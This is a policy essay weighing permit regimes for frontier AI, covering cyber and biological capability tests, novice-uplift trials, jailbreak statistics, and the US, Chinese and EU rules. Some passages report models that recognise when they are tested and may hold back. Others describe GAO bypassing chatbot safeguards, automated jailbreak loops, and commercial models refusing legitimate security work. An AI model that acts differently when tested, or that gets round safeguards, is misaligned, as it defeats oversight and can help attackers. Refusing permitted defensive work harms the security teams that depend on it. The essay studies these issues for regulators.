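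A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the security teams that repair them and the criminals who exploit them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to the research group Epoch AI. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

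In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). By late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A permit for frontier models would do little about the open models, but it might hinder the resellers if it required developers to check who their customers were.

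Safeguards also hinder defenders. Irei (2026) reports in *AIがサイバー攻撃調査を拒否？* (TechTarget Japan) that commercial models misclassify legitimate analysis of attacks as misuse and refuse to continue, sometimes in the middle of an investigation. In response, security companies have stopped relying on a single model, and some are turning to open models. A strict permit could therefore push defenders towards models it does not cover.

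One solution, included in Sexton's proposal, is staged access, which gives vetted defenders a model's strongest hacking abilities either before other users or exclusively. OpenAI already does this voluntarily. It first limited GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers while planning to release the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Approved security users can get a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests, though OpenAI still monitors them.

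Making staged access a permit condition would delay useful products, and the delay would achieve little unless defenders used the time to install repairs as well as find flaws. Attackers can learn from each published repair where a flaw was, so organisations that update slowly could end up worse off. A small water company or a volunteer who maintains free software may lack the staff that a large bank has to apply for access and use it. The regulator could reduce this inequality by reserving places for security firms that work for small organisations and hearing appeals from applicants whom a developer turned away. Firms with early access would have a commercial reason to defend the permit, as Patashnik's theory suggests, but little reason to share their advantage.

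### Findings that the companies kept back

Sometimes a capability test produces knowledge that is itself dangerous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes in detail how researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company disclosed much less in December, when it and OpenAI announced in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

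Withholding the methods is easy to defend, since publishing them could help attackers before anyone replaces the weak systems. But the statement cites no law that required the companies to report their findings, or to do so by a deadline. Both companies say they reported promptly, and outsiders cannot check that without the dates.

The government's messages about the encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were confusing. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but said in a statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to safer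 standards by mid-2027. Hospitals and banks have to decide how fast to move without the two companies' knowledge of the weaknesses.

If tests reveal a security weakness, a permit could require the developer to report it within a fixed time and keep the details secure. Ordinary incident-reporting rules might not cover it, because no attack had occurred. The law should also specify who decides when to warn everyone else, because an intelligence agency may prefer to keep the weakness secret for its own use. Even with good rules, the permitting agency would be asking the public to trust a permit whose most alarming test results were secret.

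### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. When the AI Security Institute replayed the scenario from its own incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had. Their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

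This problem affects some results more than others. If a model takes over a network in a test, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it realized it was being tested. But if it fails, the regulator now has to consider that it may have held back. Similarly, a model that refuses a request in a test may not refuse it in ordinary use. Filters that run separately from the model are less vulnerable because they screen the text that goes into and out of it.

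Supporters of a permit can reply that approval need not depend on a single test. OpenAI's safety measures for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring the full record of the model's actions, along with its written reasoning, and checking that jailbreaks found in earlier testing no longer work. Real use also produces many more situations than testers can invent. Monitoring is better suited to cyber attacks than to biological ones, since an organisation can often restore its systems after a cyber attack, but a developer cannot monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Monitoring also works only if someone acts on the warning in time, and OpenAI admits it could have acted sooner in the Hugging Face case. A permit should therefore set a deadline for responding to an alarm and give the regulator access to the records to check whether the company met it.

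## Tests of biological safeguards

Cyber testers can let a model attack a whole simulated network and see whether it takes control of it. The equivalent test in biology would mean helping an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, so nobody can run it. Testers use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and laboratory work on harmless organisms. A regulator would have to judge how closely each one resembles a real attack.

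In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, says it thinks the danger is also harder to define in biology than in cyber. A model can find a software flaw, write the attack and run it entirely on a computer. Someone who wants to start an epidemic also has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and make the procedure work. A model might help a little or a lot with each step, so SecureBio expects no clear point at which it becomes dangerous. SecureBio fears that officials would improvise in a biological scare, as they did in the Fable 5 suspension, when the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model.

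### Which ability should count

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model between the two "with some uncertainty". The company made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, in another *System Card* (2026). OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical ability on its own scale, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

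A permit law would have to set the threshold at which biological conditions apply. Anthropic's leading models would already have to meet conditions that applied from CB-1, but none would have to meet conditions that applied only from CB-2. With the higher threshold, much would depend on a judgement that the company itself calls uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Anthropic's newest model had not reached CB-2 but complained that nobody knew what score would have put it there. A company can tolerate that ambiguity in its own policy, but a regulator that refused a permit would have to explain which standard the model had failed.

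### Exams and written plans

The quickest tests are exams such as the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to pick out every correct statement in answer to difficult questions about laboratory problems. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61 per cent for OpenAI's latest model, compared with 21.6 per cent for experts. SecureBio ran the test with the biological filters off and excluded questions the model refused, so the score reflects only capability.

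These exams are cheap and easy to repeat, but they are becoming less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and a regulator could not say whether those three points made anyone more dangerous. Newer tests are closer to practical work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another OpenAI test, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, a small sample for a licensing decision.

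In expert red-teaming, skilled people use the model to attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and specialists grade the results. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

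The exercise found that the model saved participants a lot of time, but none of them produced a workable plan. Their opinions about how they would have managed without the model are also weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without it.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such comparison in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out for themselves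 which materials to request. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each person was in.

| | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core sequence | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The predictions came from a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The respondents expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the group with models did slightly worse than the group without them.

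That result does not prove the models were useless, because so few participants finished the tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 500 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean the models hindered participants, to 2.62 times. Participants with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups nonetheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

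Novices gained far more on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems related to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison with experts is rough, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

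These results could mean that models supply knowledge but the manual work is the hard part. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found a different explanation for part of the laboratory result. They reexamined the notebooks and chat transcripts for one of the hardest tasks, in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and an assembly method on paper before starting the lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right fragments, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had also requested wrong fragments and then used them. Only 29 began the final attempt with a combination and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the manual step from 21 to as much as 41 per cent.

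Many participants had therefore failed at the planning stage, often after bad advice from a model. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Those who planned correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory, so 41 per cent is probably too high for novices in general. Repeating the trial with current models could show how much has changed.

A regulator could not wait for a laboratory trial before every release, though. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access to the model. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and the paper came out six months after it ended. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial. A permit office would have to decide based on quick tests, run slow trials alongside them, and then tighten or relax the conditions on models already in use.

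### Skill and materials as barriers

Whether the quick tests justify strict conditions depends on how much attackers' lack of laboratory experience protects the public. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the know-how that people are supposed to gain only through practice. In dialogues with three models from 2024, they obtained accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They also discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

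People with accurate instructions may still fail to produce a virus, however. In the laboratory trial, 73 of the 77 people with access to models failed to complete the core sequence, even though the organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials they needed. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Someone who built a bomb is also an unusual case, because case studies rarely cover people who tried and failed.

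Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills that differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn techniques such as measuring small volumes or keeping samples sterile. Diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

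The cell-culture result supports them. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. That makes the danger look greater, but it also weakens the case for a permit a little. If people can learn the manual skills from videos, a safeguard on a model will not stop them. It can withhold only what the model adds, such as correct planning and help when an experiment fails. On the present evidence, most beginners would still fail for lack of experience, but a regulator should not count inexperience as a safeguard, because nobody has measured how much of a barrier it remains for people using current models.

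### Getting past the safeguards

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what outside testing can achieve. One of its tests asks a model to help get an order for hazardous DNA past suppliers' checks. With the separate filters turned off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them all from the start.

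The faulty layer, the model's own refusals, still mattered because someone might find a way around the filters, and OpenAI can turn the filters off for trusted users. Suppose the filters and the refusals each miss one request in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only one request in 10,000, but the second layer adds nothing against a trick that defeats both. OpenAI repaired the fault voluntarily. SecureBio points out that nothing yet requires a developer to act on an evaluator's findings. A permit would create that requirement.

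Zhang and colleagues found much weaker protection in 2025. Of their participants, 89.6 per cent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. All four produced feasible plans for an attack in under 12 hours each, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November. The safeguards reacted in every case, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but GAO's investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked with experts and by other means that the plans were viable.

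GAO tested plans for physical attacks, none of them biological, so its findings are evidence about safeguards in general. Developers may protect biology more heavily than other subjects, as the full refusals in SecureBio's test suggest. Still, four failures out of four make it hard to accept a company's assurance that its safeguards work just because they react. GAO also noted that the information was not new, but that the chatbots combined it within hours instead of weeks or months.

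Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent because the filter was stopping too much of this work. The company kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology. Under a permit, a regulator would want to know how many of the newly allowed requests could help an attacker before agreeing to the change, and biologists would want a quick decision.

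### What a clean test proves

When every attempt to get past a model's safeguards fails, testers can calculate an upper limit on the remaining risk. Suppose they make 3,000 independent attempts to get forbidden biological help from the model, and all of them fail. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about one in 1,000. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

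A test showing that at most one in 1,000 attempts succeeds cannot rule out 100 successes a month if hostile users make 100,000 attempts a month.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate not excluded | Possible successes in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The true number of successes could still be zero, and a success here means getting one harmful answer, which is far short of building a weapon. But a regulator that wanted to rule out more than one success a month would need 300,000 test attempts with no successes, and would have to repeat them whenever the developer significantly changed the model or the filters.

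The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that attackers behave like the testers, and neither is likely to be true. If the 3,000 attempts were 30 ideas, each reworded 100 times, and all the rewordings of an idea succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only 30 independent results. The upper limit would then be about 9.5 per cent, or 9,500 successes a month.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts, and GAO has described automated attacks in which AI systems rewrite a harmful request, judge the result and try again until a version gets through. If one wording in 1,000 works, a program that tries 1,000 wordings at random has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one. The attacker can then reuse or share that wording, and the success rate for everyone who has it rises from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The time a developer takes to close a known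 gap may therefore matter more than the refusal rate on the day of approval.

A permit application should report how many different methods the testers tried, how much time they had to adapt them and how much help they had from other models, because a result such as "no successes in 3,000 attempts" is useful only with those details.

### Protections outside the model

Some defences do not depend on the AI model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Health authorities can look for unusual pathogens in sewage or patient samples to detect outbreaks earlier. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that sets out nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but it mostly cannot stop a state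 programme, which other governments have to deter. No filter on a commercial model will stop a government with its own laboratories, so a safety case for a permit should name the attackers it covers.

DNA screening is especially valuable because it works wherever the attacker got the instructions, including from an open-weight model that no permit covers. But attackers can order from suppliers that do not screen, and models can help them evade those that do. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8 per cent on SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening software. The score is not an estimate of how many real orders would get through, but it shows that the two protections are not independent, since a model whose safeguards fail may also help its users evade screening.

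The best argument for making a permit depend on outside protections is that they affect how much harm a model can do, so a regulator that looks only at the model will misjudge the risk. Suppose that 100 people a month got past a model's safeguards and tried to order dangerous DNA. Screening that caught 90 per cent of them would leave 10, but screening that caught half would leave 50. To get back to 10, the developer would have to cut the number who got past its safeguards to 20. Demonstrating a limit five times lower would take 15,000 test attempts without a breach, instead of 3,000.

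But an AI developer cannot make a DNA supplier check its customers or a health department test sewage. If the law withheld permits until every supplier screened its orders, one careless supplier could keep a safe model off the market, and AI companies would have good reason to attack the whole system. They would also have a reason to lobby for better screening. That is the idea's most attractive feature, but Congress could get the same result by regulating the suppliers directly. If permits depended less strictly on screening, a company might point to good screening as a reason to relax its own filters.

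The most workable arrangement would hold developers only to conditions they can meet and have the regulator review the outside protections regularly. If screening got worse, the regulator could require stricter filters or limit certain abilities to verified biologists. The regulator could also require developers to warn screening companies, before a release, about weaknesses their tests had revealed.

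Outbreak detection deserves less weight in a permit decision. It can reduce deaths, but it starts working only after an attack, and it does little against a toxin that does not spread from person to person. It also may not reveal whether a model helped the attacker. After a suspicious outbreak, the agency that approved the leading models could face accusations that neither it nor its critics could settle, unless the developers had kept records that investigators could search.

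## AI approval and disclosure rules already in force

Governments have begun deciding whether AI models can be released, without waiting for better tests. In summer 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit a launch, although no American law requires a permit for a frontier model. Since 2023, China has required companies to file AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. The European Union and California mostly let developers decide whether to release a model, but require them to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents.

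### From testing agreements to an executive order

Until spring 2026, federal testing of AI models rested on voluntary agreements, the first of which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. On 5 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can test their models before and after release, and the companies may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Officials were reportedly considering whether to require clearance for new models.

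The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model. The May draft would have allowed up to 90, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

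That order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires officials to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model is covered, let the government examine it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days run before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. Participation is voluntary for developers. The order does not mention biological risks, and it provides for testing models' abilities but not their safeguards.

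Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section and does not stop an agency from using powers it already has under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a power it already had under another law.

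### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*).

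This was a new use of export law. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Lutnick's letter treated remote access to a model as an export and the model as controlled technology. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to cover foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown nonetheless thought the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described concern among other developers and their customers, one of whom sued.

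Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected that no tester had found a method that broadly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that if a narrow flaw justified a recall, the same standard could stop nearly all new frontier models. It wanted a statute to set out a transparent process for such decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the law behind it, so the analysis had to start from Anthropic's description.

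On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 unchanged. Four days later he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic added more safeguards, while Sexton complained that the government never explained what had changed. Both accounts could be true. Other developers could have learned from a published decision which safeguard had been missing and what was enough to replace it.

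### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to all its users on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). News broke on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

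| Model | What the government did | How the restriction ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Required an export licence from 12 June | Exempted some partners on 26 June and everyone on 30 June | 14 to 18 days |
| Fable 5 | Required an export licence from 12 June | Dropped the requirement on 30 June | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview on 26 June | Cleared a broad launch by 8 July | About 12 days |

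OpenAI faced only a request, not a legal order like Anthropic's. It called the limited preview a "short-term step" and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

### The unpublished framework

That process was supposed to come from the voluntary framework ordered on 2 June. The White House finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It then decided not to publish the framework. The tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to The Next Web. Companies at a White House meeting in early August could read the document but not scan or photograph it.

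Most public information about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a secure environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) quotes one person as saying that the definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean".

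The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The framework therefore does no more than most of the bills to keep criminals from getting such models.

The framework also has no process for reporting incidents publicly, though OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks before. The White House next responded with another voluntary agreement.

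On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and vaguely mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". By November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

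### A weakened testing centre

The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Changes in who controls CAISI matter more than its new name. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A week later, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

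*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the job permanently since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more money and prominence.

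If CAISI publishes nothing, it cannot build the reputation that Carpenter thinks a regulator needs. Few people outside the government would know how good its advice had been if a later president wanted to ignore it.

### Licensing in fact

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although no law or single step created one. The president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. According to the paper, the export controls made companies afraid to refuse a programme that had been voluntary. OpenAI saw what had happened to Anthropic and accepted a limited launch two weeks later.

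The left-leaning think tank does not object to the power itself. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it fears that secret rules would allow abuse. An administration could give its own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the opposition, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's in which the president's family had invested. The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president.

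The administration answers that the system is voluntary and that the June order disclaims licensing. The vice president told the September gathering that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Sacks presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Mayer Brown also offered a narrow reading of the export controls, in which the department was responding to the offensive abilities of particular models and claimed no authority over AI models in general.

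Another reason to doubt that fear explains OpenAI's behaviour is that the company may have seen some sense in a staged launch of GPT-5.6. It later limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers as part of its own release plan. But Altman publicly introduced the GPT-5.6 launch as "bad news", so it is hard to believe he would have chosen it.

The events of June and July look like licensing. Anthropic could not lawfully serve foreign users without permission, and OpenAI waited for clearance before its broad launch. The August framework, as people have described it, is closer to testing before release, because a company can decline to take part and can release its model if the government does nothing. Companies still face the threat of another letter from Commerce, which links the framework to the earlier restrictions. How voluntary the framework is will become clear only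 if a company releases a covered model without review and the government has to decide how to respond.

For smaller companies, the secrecy may matter more than whether the system counts as a licence. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies invited to the August meeting agreed to the framework, while smaller labs objected to rules they could not read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had mostly been left out and that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published. Stigler's theory would predict this arrangement, in which the established companies helped to write the framework and carry a light burden while everyone else faces uncertainty. In October Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it (Conner, 2026,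 *The Many Open Questions*).

The US government has stopped one frontier model within hours and delayed another by request, so the government's lack of power is a weaker argument for a permit law than it was in 2025. The stronger argument is that companies have no published standard to meet, the process includes no appeal, and decisions depend on what the president wants. A successor could revoke the June order in a day or use the same export powers far more aggressively.

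In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. The testing institute founded under Biden survived, but in 2025 the new administration dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

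### China's filing system

China comes closest to a standing permit. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. The filing is legally a record, not a licence, but in practice companies submit their models and test results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and wait for that office and the national one to accept them.

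A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the assessment should show. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones.

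The limit on unnecessary refusals would be worth copying, since it protects legitimate users like those Anthropic's biology filter was blocking. The pass marks would be too lenient, because a model could fail 100 of 1,000 questions and still qualify. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for help with a pathogen. None of the five groups is devoted to cyber attacks or biological weapons. The system shows that a government can approve AI services in large numbers, but it provides little evidence of how well a government could judge dangerous abilities.

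The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has been able to handle the volume of filings. It had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Companies that build a product on a model already on file need only a simpler local registration, so the regulator doesn't have to examine the same model hundreds of times. The CAC also acts against services already on the market. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of content.

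China's government made its main concessions before the rules took effect. The April 2023 draft would have covered research, required content to be true and accurate, and set its own fines. The final version exempted research and services not offered to the public in China, called for measures to improve accuracy, and relied on penalties in existing laws. The exemption lets a Chinese company publish a model's parameters for foreigners without filing a chatbot with regulators at home.

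The filing system has lasted more than three years, but without an election that could replace the government. It also serves the Communist Party's interest in controlling what people read, which gives it the kind of official protector that Leicht's account would suggest. An American permit that did only what its supporters intend would have no such protector, and gaining one would make the permit more dangerous.

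### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has the most detailed published rules, and they do not require approval of a frontier model before release. Under the AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to regulators. The developer decides whether the model is ready, but the Commission can later demand information, require changes or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

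These duties began on 2 August 2025, but under the Act the Commission could not fine model developers until a year later. During that year, companies followed the rules because they expected enforcement or wanted to be seen complying. Most of the leading developers signed a code of practice that explains how to meet the duties, including those on cyber and biological risks. Meta was free to refuse, and did, because the code was only one way of complying.

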